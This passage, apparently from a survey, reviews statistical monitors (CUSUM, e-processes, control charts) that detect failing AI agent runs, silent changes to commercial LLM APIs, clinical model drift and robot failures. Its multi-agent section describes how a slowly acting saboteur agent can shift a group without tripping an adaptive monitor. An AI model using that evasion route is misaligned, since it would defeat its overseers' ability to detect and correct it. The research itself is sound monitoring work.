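- how new the current screen is, which counts against suspicion

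The monitor standardises the six signals, adds them up and feeds the sum to a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5. Learn-then-Test calibration on successful runs sets the threshold so that, with 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate stays within the chosen limit.

| False-alarm budget | Threshold | Successful runs with an alarm | Failures caught | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.70 | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
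| 10% | 16.97 | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 5.47 | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

These rates use the same successful runs that set the threshold. In 200 random splits of the data, with separate runs for fitting, calibration and testing, the monitor caught 24%, 41% and 56% of failures on average. The false-alarm rate exceeded its budget in 2.0% to 6.5% of the splits, close to the 5% that the calibration allows.

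The median lead time falls as the threshold is lowered because lower thresholds also catch shorter runs, which have less time left after an alarm. Within a single run, lowering the threshold never delays the alarm, so any failure caught at the strictest setting has at least as much lead time at the others. At a 10% budget, the median lead time is 31 steps, while the median failed run lasts only 23. At least half of the 30 failures caught must therefore have lasted more than 31 steps.

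The thresholds are also far apart. Halving the number of false alarms takes an increase of about 9 points between the two lower thresholds and about 18 between the two higher ones. If false alarms became exponentially rarer as the threshold rose, these increases would be equal. They may differ because a few successful runs look unusual from start to finish, so their totals keep climbing. But only seven false alarms remain at the highest threshold, so the 18-point figure is uncertain.

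### How far run length explains the alarms

Failed runs in *CURA* were on average 2.4 times as long as successful ones, which gave the monitor more chances to raise an alarm. If false alarms were equally likely at every step, a rate of 6.6% in successful runs would correspond to about 15% in failed ones. The monitor caught 42% of failures, so the additional chance alarms expected in longer runs do not explain most of its detections.

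But a long run is a sign of failure, because an agent in difficulty keeps trying. The agent's claims of success were right 88% of the time when made within ten steps and 41% of the time when made after fifty. A much simpler monitor could therefore ignore what the agent does and alarm at a fixed step. The next table compares this rule with the six-signal monitor and a CUSUM of token counts. All three use thresholds set by the same calibration method, and their actual false-alarm rates were similar at each budget.

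| False-alarm budget | Six signals: failures caught | Token CUSUM: failures caught | Fixed step: failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 of 71 | 19 of 71 | 13 of 71 (step 74) |
| 10% | 30 of 71 | 24 of 71 | 24 of 71 (step 40) |
| 20% | 43 of 71 | 27 of 71 | 33 of 71 (step 26) |

At a 10% budget, an alarm fixed at step 40 catches 24 failures and the six-signal monitor catches 30, a difference that could be due to chance. At 20%, the six-signal monitor catches ten more failures than the fixed-step alarm and sixteen more than the token CUSUM, which is better evidence that the other signals help. At 5% its advantage over token counts disappears, and in the held-out test it caught slightly fewer failures than the token CUSUM. *CURA* gives no lead times for the simpler rules, so the comparison doesn't show which alarm comes first.

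Scores calculated after the runs ended show an even smaller advantage. Total token count had an AUROC of 0.802, and a combination of eight signals had 0.828, a difference that was not statistically significant. A combination without tokens or step count reached 0.808. Run length may still have affected it, because some of its signals are the maximum unusualness in a run, which tends to rise as the run gets longer. For the unusualness of a step's duration and size, the maximum had an AUROC of 0.79 and the mean had 0.71.

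Comparing runs that are still active at the same step would separate the two explanations. If failing runs had higher totals than successful ones at step 20, the totals would reflect more than run length. A plot in *CURA* suggests this, because the typical totals of failed and successful runs separate early. Runs drop out of the plot as they end, so its later part compares fewer, longer runs.

The monitor caught 17 of 28 failures on tasks that involve several applications, where the agent often struggled for a long time. It caught 2 of 9 in the web browser and none of the 5 in the word processor and media player. Most of the failures it missed were short runs in which nothing looked irregular and the agent confidently reported success.

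On a weaker agent with 7 billion parameters, 147 runs reached the 100-step limit. Token and step counts alone gave an AUROC of 0.784, and adding the behavioural signals lowered it to 0.768. The monitor's threshold also transferred poorly. The false-alarm rate tripled when a stronger model did the planning for the original agent. Dubey's result with Llama was similar but more severe.

CUSUM alarms led to useful interventions. In reruns of 70 failed tasks, alarms triggered the use of a stronger model. The monitor raised an alarm in only 38 of the reruns, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded. Using the stronger model to plan every task from the start also led to 23 successes. The experiment did not test interventions at random times, so it does not show how much the alarm's timing contributed.

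### Testing the whole sequence of scores

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses scores from a verifier, a separate model that judges after each step whether the agent is likely to succeed. It treats all the scores so far as one observation and measures how much more likely that whole sequence would be in a failed run than in a successful one. A CUSUM instead treats each score separately and adds the results. Because *E-valuator* doesn't assume that scores are independent, several similar scores in a row do not automatically count as repeated evidence.

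Sadhuka and colleagues do not know these probabilities, so they train a classifier for each step on past runs with known outcomes. The classifier for step $t$ takes the first $t$ scores and estimates the chance $g_t$ that the run will succeed. If a share π of all runs succeed, the evidence of failure is

$$M_t = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

For example, suppose 80% of runs succeed, but the scores so far have reduced this run's estimated chance of success to 20%. The odds of failure are then 4 to 1 instead of 1 to 4, so $M_t$ is 16. If only half of all runs succeeded, the same 20% estimate would give an $M_t$ of 4.

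With exact probabilities, $M_t$ would be an e-process, and a threshold of 1/α would limit false alarms to a fraction α of successful runs. Estimated probabilities can break this guarantee, and thresholds derived from e-process theory led to too many false alarms on several datasets that Sadhuka and colleagues tested. They therefore calibrate the threshold on the highest value $M_t$ reaches in each complete successful run, which limits false alarms however poor the classifiers are.

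Run length can also affect this method, because each classifier trains only on runs that reached its step, while π is the success rate of all runs. If failed runs last longer, a run that reaches step 20 is more likely to fail than the average run, whatever its scores, so $M_t$ rises. Run length is legitimate evidence, but some of any gain over the verifier's latest score may come from it rather than from combining scores.

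Sadhuka and colleagues evaluated the sequence test on six sets of questions with three agents. The most relevant comparison is with a threshold on the verifier's latest score, calibrated in the same way. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, with the false-alarm rate limited to 40%, the sequence test caught 78% of failures and the latest-score threshold caught 36%. On the MATH problem set, with a limit of 30%, the sequence test stopped failing runs after an average of 5.5 steps, while the other methods took at least 6.8.

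The HotpotQA gap partly reflects how much of the false-alarm budget each method used. The sequence test raised false alarms in 31% of successful runs, and the latest-score threshold in only 12%. A likely cause is that the HotpotQA verifier, Claude Haiku 3.5, writes its probability as text and so may use only a few round numbers. If many runs share the same lowest score, a threshold must flag all of them or none. Combining several scores produces more distinct values, so the designer can get closer to the budget. Comparing the methods at equal actual false-alarm rates would show how much of the gap remains.

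### The case for a single threshold

In the workshop paper *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about the simple rule. Their monitor raises an alarm as soon as the verifier's latest score falls below a fixed level. They calibrate that level in two ways, one that limits the false-alarm rate on average and one that limits it with high probability. They compare the two resulting monitors with two versions of E-valuator, giving all four the same scores and calibration data.

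Which approach caught more failures depended on the dataset. On solutions to MATH problems, the stricter version of the threshold and the calibrated sequence test caught similar shares. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, the sequence test caught the most. The threshold did best on FineHarm, a set of single responses with a verifier trained to detect harm token by token, where its detection rate was close to 100%.

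The threshold raised alarms earlier on average in all these tests. On MATH, it flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. Schirmer and colleagues measure delay as the share of the output completed before the alarm, averaged only over the failures each monitor caught. As in Itkin's comparison, a monitor can therefore appear slower because it catches additional failures late. This effect cannot explain the threshold's earlier alarms on FineHarm, where it also caught more failures.

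Sadhuka and colleagues found the reverse on MATH, where the sequence test was faster than a latest-score threshold. They measured steps rather than shares of the output, and their definition does not specify how failures without an alarm enter the average. If those failures count at full length, a monitor that catches more failures also gets a lower average. Sadhuka and colleagues also monitored Claude Sonnet 4 with an older verifier, while Schirmer and colleagues monitored Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B with a newer one. Given these differences, the two results do not directly contradict each other.

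The quality of the score affected detection more than the choice between these rules. For Mistral's MATH solutions, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with the model's own token probabilities, scoring each step by its least likely token. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the detection rate fell from over 90% to around 50%. All four monitors lost power, so testing the whole sequence did not make up for the weaker score.

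### When accumulation should help in short runs

Even in a ten-step run, how the evidence is spread determines whether it is better to test each score separately or to test their sum. Suppose the scores are independent and normally distributed, and at most 10% of successful runs may set off an alarm. If a failure raises every score by one standard deviation, a threshold on single scores catches 63% of failures, while a threshold on the sum catches 97%. If a failure instead raises one score by four standard deviations and leaves the others unchanged, the single-score threshold catches 96% and the threshold on the sum catches 49%.

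Mathematical solutions are often closer to the second case, because one wrong step can ruin the answer and a good verifier gives that step a low score. The verifiers also read everything up to the current step. Llama Guard's latest score for a conversation already reflects the earlier turns. A simple threshold on that score is therefore not memoryless, because the verifier has already accumulated the earlier evidence. Adding up such scores can count the same evidence several times.

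The result of Schirmer and colleagues should hold when the verifier is accurate, rereads the whole run and can recognise a failure from one decisive step. Their rule also needs the least data, because it has only one number to set, but it cannot adjust for scores that normally change during a run. If a verifier is always less certain in the first few steps, a fixed threshold must be low enough to avoid raising alarms there, which makes later alarms too slow. Schirmer and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each step.

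The advantage that Sadhuka and colleagues report should hold when individual scores are coarse or noisy and their pattern over time is informative. A falling series of scores, for example, may predict failure better than any single score. Learning such patterns requires labelled failures as well as successes. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred runs were enough, but an operator with a new agent may have plenty of successful runs and few examples of the failure that matters.

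A CUSUM of the kind that Dubey and *CURA* use needs data only from healthy runs and suits failures that begin partway through and then persist. Dubey's evidence suggests that it takes about nine steps after the onset to gain a large advantage over a memoryless rule. Sequence tests instead assess whether the run as a whole belongs with the failures. With exact probabilities, such a test would react slowly to a late failure, as would any running total without a reset. The tests on MATH provide little evidence about this difference because the solutions are short and have no marked onset. Long agent runs with known late onsets would provide a fairer comparison, especially if all the monitors received the same scores.

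## Systems monitored across many runs

A monitor can also watch a whole service, such as a language model that thousands of customers use or a robot that repeats its tasks every day. Each step is then a scheduled check, a batch of cases or a complete run. The formulas for delay still apply, but they give the delay in steps, and the length of a step depends on how the operator samples the service.

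### From steps to days

The CUSUM from the worked example takes about 14 steps to detect a signal of strength 1, which is about two weeks with daily checks or 14 hours with hourly checks. Hourly checks also create 24 times as many opportunities for false alarms, so keeping the same number of false alarms per year requires an ARL 24 times as long. This requires a higher threshold, which adds about 6 steps and brings the delay to about 20 hours. This calculation assumes that hourly scores are as independent as daily ones, which is doubtful if the service's load or hardware varies over the day.

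Grouping cases into batches adds little delay when the change is small, but it can add much more when the change is large. Suppose a fault raises the score of each case by a tenth of a standard deviation. Averaging 100 independent cases makes the noise ten times smaller, so the signal strength is 1 per batch and the alarm comes after about 14 batches, or 1,400 cases. A case-by-case CUSUM, tuned for the weaker signal and with the same ARL in cases, also needs about 1,400. If the fault instead raises each score by a full standard deviation, a suitably tuned case-by-case CUSUM needs about 23 cases, while the batch monitor has to wait for its batch of 100 to fill.

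Monitors that count errors must also wait for the true outcome. A hospital must wait 30 days to learn whether a patient returned within that time, and no alarm rule can shorten this delay.

### Live services with unannounced changes

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, monitored commercial language models using only the access a paying customer has. They looked for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely. At the lowest temperature, a model normally starts its answer to a prompt with the same token every time, but on these prompts tiny numerical differences between runs can change which of the two it produces. Even a slight change to the model tends to separate the two probabilities enough that it always produces the same token.

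The baseline consists of 50 answers to each of five such prompts. Each later check collects three answers per prompt and measures how much their frequencies differ from those in the baseline, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no answer in common). On nine open models with deliberate changes, a single check had an AUROC of 0.90. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The best competing method that also uses only the model's output reached an AUROC of 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at $67.

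In the live test, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) once a day for 23 days. They counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. A public changelog confirms the change at one of them, where the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

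An operator who used this rule live would not learn of a change until at least four days after it happened, and would not learn of a change that the provider reversed sooner. Chauvin and colleagues report no alarm delays and cannot say how many changes the monitor missed. For most of the eight changes, nobody outside the provider knows the true onset.

A requirement like this is necessary because single checks are noisy. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, three fresh answers agree by chance a quarter of the time, which gives a distance of 0.5. This happens on all five prompts at once in about one in 1,000 checks, even when nothing has changed. A monitor that alarmed on one such check would raise a false alarm about once every three years if it checked daily, and about nine times a year if it checked hourly.

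Hourly checks of the monitored endpoints would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, so cost does not prevent faster detection. Coverage is a greater limitation, because 22% of the 131 endpoints in a separate survey had no suitable prompt. An alarm also shows only that something changed, not whether the change was damaging, because a harmless update can break a tie just as easily.

Faults that affect only some requests are harder to catch. Chauvin and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of infrastructure bugs in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If the faulty servers always gave one of two tied answers, that answer's overall frequency would rise only from 50% to 58%, a distance of 0.08. The rule with a limit of 0.5 would miss this change, but a running total over many checks could eventually detect it.

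### A real update in recorded data

Recordings made before and after a known update contain a real change that starts at a known time. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built test streams from the 60 days before and the 60 days after a model update. They used clinical notes that an AI system had drafted for doctors in a rheumatology department, together with the doctors' edits.

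Their monitor is an e-detector with a baseline of only 30 examples. Before each new note arrives, it uses the earlier notes to estimate when and how the notes may have changed, and it bets on that estimate. At the same nominal ARL, monitors that kept revising the estimate detected the update sooner than monitors with a fixed measure of change. One version expresses its estimates as yes-or-no questions about the text. Its output showed that doctors restructured the draft or removed unnecessary content less often after the update, which gives an operator more information than an alarm alone.

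The ARL guarantee holds only in the limit of a large baseline sample, though simulations suggested that 30 examples were enough. Delays are measured in notes, so the same monitor would take ten times as many days to raise an alarm in a department that wrote a tenth as many notes per day.

### Injected shifts in a clinical audit

*KAISEN* tests a CUSUM on simulated patients, so the onset of the change is known exactly. The score is the gap in the model's true-positive rate or false-positive rate, whichever gap is larger, between patients who are on Medicaid or uninsured and patients with commercial insurance. Each score covers a window of 1,200 patients. The test uses 48 streams of 40 windows, one for each of 16 diseases in each of three simulated cohorts. The first eight windows set the baseline. From window 20, the model increasingly misses sick patients in the Medicaid or uninsured group.

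The threshold is a multiple of the standard deviation of the baseline scores, with a fixed minimum. The fourth column of the table is a recalculation that counts each missed shift as a delay of 20 windows, the time left in the stream.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | Shifts found | Mean delay of those found | Mean delay with misses as 20 | False alarms | Streams with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
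| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 4.2 windows | 59 | 11 |
| 6 (reference) | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 5.4 windows | 27 | 5 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 6.4 windows | 11 | 3 |

At the reference threshold, the model scores about 3,000 patients between the onset of a shift and the average alarm. According to *KAISEN*, the published delays understate how much a strict threshold delays detection because they leave out the shifts that it misses. Raising the threshold from 4 to 8 delays the alarm by about 1,700 patients based on the published averages, or about 2,700 when missed shifts are counted.

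*KAISEN* gives an ARL of 21 windows at the reference threshold, calculated by dividing the total number of normal windows by the number of false alarms. If false alarms came at random with that ARL, about 43% of streams would have at least one in the 12 normal windows before the shift, but only 10% did. All 27 false alarms came from five streams in a single cohort, so an average over all the streams doesn't describe any of them well.

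An inaccurate baseline could produce this pattern. The scores have a standard deviation of about 0.05, so if windows are independent, a mean estimated from eight of them has a standard error of about 0.018. The allowance is only 0.005. If the estimate is two standard errors too low, the total rises by about 0.03 per window even when nothing is wrong. Over 12 windows it rises by about 0.36, which exceeds the average threshold of 0.31. If the estimate is too high, detection is slower. *KAISEN* points to another cause for the misses. Seven of them came from one cohort, which had the noisiest baseline, so the rule gave it the highest threshold.

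The noise is large because the true-positive rate depends only on patients in the disadvantaged group who have the disease, and each window contains few of them. Of 1,200 patients in a window, about 360 belong to the disadvantaged group, and perhaps 60 to 140 of those have the disease.

### Buying few labels

Determining the true outcome may require an expert, so an operator may pay to label only a small share of cases. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026), a single-author preprint, studies how having few labels delays the alarm. The monitor receives every input for free, but the operator pays for each label, which shows whether the model was wrong. The monitor should raise an alarm when the error rate exceeds a tolerated limit.

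Buying labels at a constant low rate multiplies the delay. In one of Cao's tests, a monitor with every label needs about 2,500 cases by the first-order formula. Labelling one case in 500 raises this to about 1.27 million. A better monitor buys few labels while the results look normal and switches to buying every label when they look suspicious. If *b* is the share of cases it labels under normal conditions, Cao proves that the worst-case mean delay is, to first order, at least

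$$\frac{\ln A}{h} + \frac{1}{b}.$$

Here *A* sets the limit on false alarms, and *h* is the divergence per label between the new error rate and the tolerated one. The first term is the usual time needed to gather evidence. The second is the wait for the next label if the error rate changes just after the monitor obtains one, which is 100 cases when the budget allows labels for 1% of cases. No rule that uses only past labels to decide when to request the next one can avoid this wait.

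The proof limits the chance of a false alarm within an initial period because limiting the ARL is not enough. Cao gives a counterexample for a 1% label budget, in which a monitor alarms on the first case in 99% of streams and requests every label in the remaining 1%. This monitor stays within budget on average and can have any ARL, yet when it does not alarm on the first case, it detects changes as fast as a monitor with unlimited labels.

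Monitors waited far longer than the bound requires. In a simulation where the error rate rose from 7% to 14%, with a tolerated limit of 10%, the mean delay of the fastest label-only monitor rose from 4,692 to 20,601 cases as the budget shrank. The extra delay compared with buying every label was 33 to 39 times 1/*b*. This is probably because such a monitor stops buying whenever the first few labels look normal, which often happens at a 14% error rate, so it may go through many cycles of starting and stopping before it keeps buying.

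A monitor can raise an alarm sooner if it buys labels when inputs are unusual. In the same simulation, a monitor that did this took about 1,300 cases to raise an alarm at every budget. Cao also tested two models trained on Californians, one predicting income and the other travel time to work, on resampled US census records from states where their error rates were too high. The table gives the input-triggered monitor's delay and how many times longer the best of three label-only monitors took.

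| Label budget | Income: input-triggered | Income: label-only | Travel time: input-triggered | Travel time: label-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,063–2,030 cases | 3.4–3.6 times | 838–1,029 cases | 4.4–4.6 times |
| 0.5% | 1,131–2,118 cases | 5.7–5.9 times | 847–1,042 cases | 7.5–7.6 times |
| 0.2% | 1,245–2,230 cases | 12.2–12.9 times | 858–1,051 cases | 18.4–19.5 times |

These are natural differences between states, but the switch from one state to another is artificial and abrupt.

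The input trigger can miss a rise in errors when the inputs stay the same. When Cao raised the error rate without changing the inputs, the input-triggered travel-time monitor with a 0.2% budget missed the change in all 500 streams, each 200,000 cases long. A hybrid that also requested labels on the basis of earlier ones missed it in 49. The input trigger can also request far more labels than budgeted, because the budget applies only while the inputs resemble those used for calibration. The income model made fewer errors in Washington, DC, than in California, but the inputs differed, so the monitor requested over 99% of the labels in Washington.

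### Systems that are supposed to change

A service that learns from its users needs a baseline that allows for legitimate change. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five language-model agents that exchange answers and remember what they hear. The correct answers to 10 of their 50 questions change over time, so a well-functioning group has to keep updating its answers to those questions.

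At each step the monitor collects every agent's answers to all the questions, at least 250 responses, and reduces them to one number that describes the state of the group. It alarms when this number is too many standard deviations from the mean of a reference period. This is a Shewhart chart, which keeps no running total. With a fixed reference period of 200 steps, the chart raised repeated alarms as the agents learned, but it raised few when the reference was the most recent 200 steps.

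Helm and colleagues then made one agent answer with a meaningless stock phrase, starting at step 400 and rising to 75% of its replies. The adaptive chart raised several alarms in a row when this rise took 10 steps or fewer. When it took 800 steps, the group's number stayed mostly within the limits, even though the other agents' accuracy fell and stayed lower.

An adaptive chart can miss a slow change. If the number rises in a straight line for longer than the reference period, the reference mean lags behind by half a period, but the rise also inflates the standard deviation. Without noise, the latest value is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, whatever the slope, so even a limit of two standard deviations would never produce an alarm from the trend alone.

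Helm and colleagues prove that for any adaptive chart of this kind, a slow enough saboteur can shift the group by any amount below a certain ceiling without being detected. They conjecture that every monitor must either flag legitimate learning or miss slow sabotage. Atarmla's blind set supports a similar conclusion, but only where harmless change can look the same as the fault.

The experiments do not show how long a live monitor would take to raise an alarm, because the calculation of the group's number uses the whole recording, including later steps that a live monitor would not have. A simple stand-in also replaced the language model in the 100 repetitions of each condition to save money. Slower sabotage again triggered fewer alarms at every setting of the limits.

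### A monitor that learns from each run

Outcome labels can help a monitor adapt without coming to treat failures as normal. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) monitored robots that follow instructions in everyday language, such as putting an object in a particular place. Their monitor raises an alarm during a run if its risk score passes a threshold. After each run, it receives a success or failure label and uses it to refit the last layer of the network that computes the score.

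The threshold follows the update rule that Atarmla analysed, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%, except that it moves only after successful runs. The rule must exclude failed runs because a monitor should alarm in all of them. When Jadhav and colleagues updated the threshold after every run, correct alarms raised it until the monitor flagged only 29% of failures, compared with 94% when they updated it only after successful runs.

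In simulation, the false-alarm rate was 8.2% to 8.9% over whole test streams in which lighting, objects, camera position or wear changed without notice. When the lighting and objects changed together, it rose to between 19% and 37%. Under this compound drift, 45% to 78% of runs failed, so a 60-run block had only about 13 to 33 successes, which left few chances to adjust the threshold. The theoretical guarantee is too loose to be useful over so short a period. It limits the gap between the actual and target false-alarm rates to 21 divided by the number of successes, which is about 2 percentage points after 1,000 successes but more than 100 after 20.

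A monitor that learns from new runs takes time to adapt to a change. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, switching without warning to a new task and a new version of the robot's control model. In the first ten runs after a switch, the learning monitor ranked failures no better than a frozen copy, with an AUROC of 0.53 for both. By runs 21 to 30, its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.51 for the frozen copy. Retraining the monitor only after a separate detector had detected the change worked less well. In the simulated tasks used for development, the detector responded a median of 17 runs late, and retraining at that point made the monitor's ranking worse than leaving it frozen.

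The real recordings give no usable false-alarm rate, because five calibration runs are too few to set a 10% threshold. In live use, unlike in replays, an operator who stops every run that sets off an alarm never learns which of those runs would have succeeded. The threshold then falls after each successful run without an alarm but never rises after a false alarm, so false alarms become steadily more frequent unless the operator lets some flagged runs continue.
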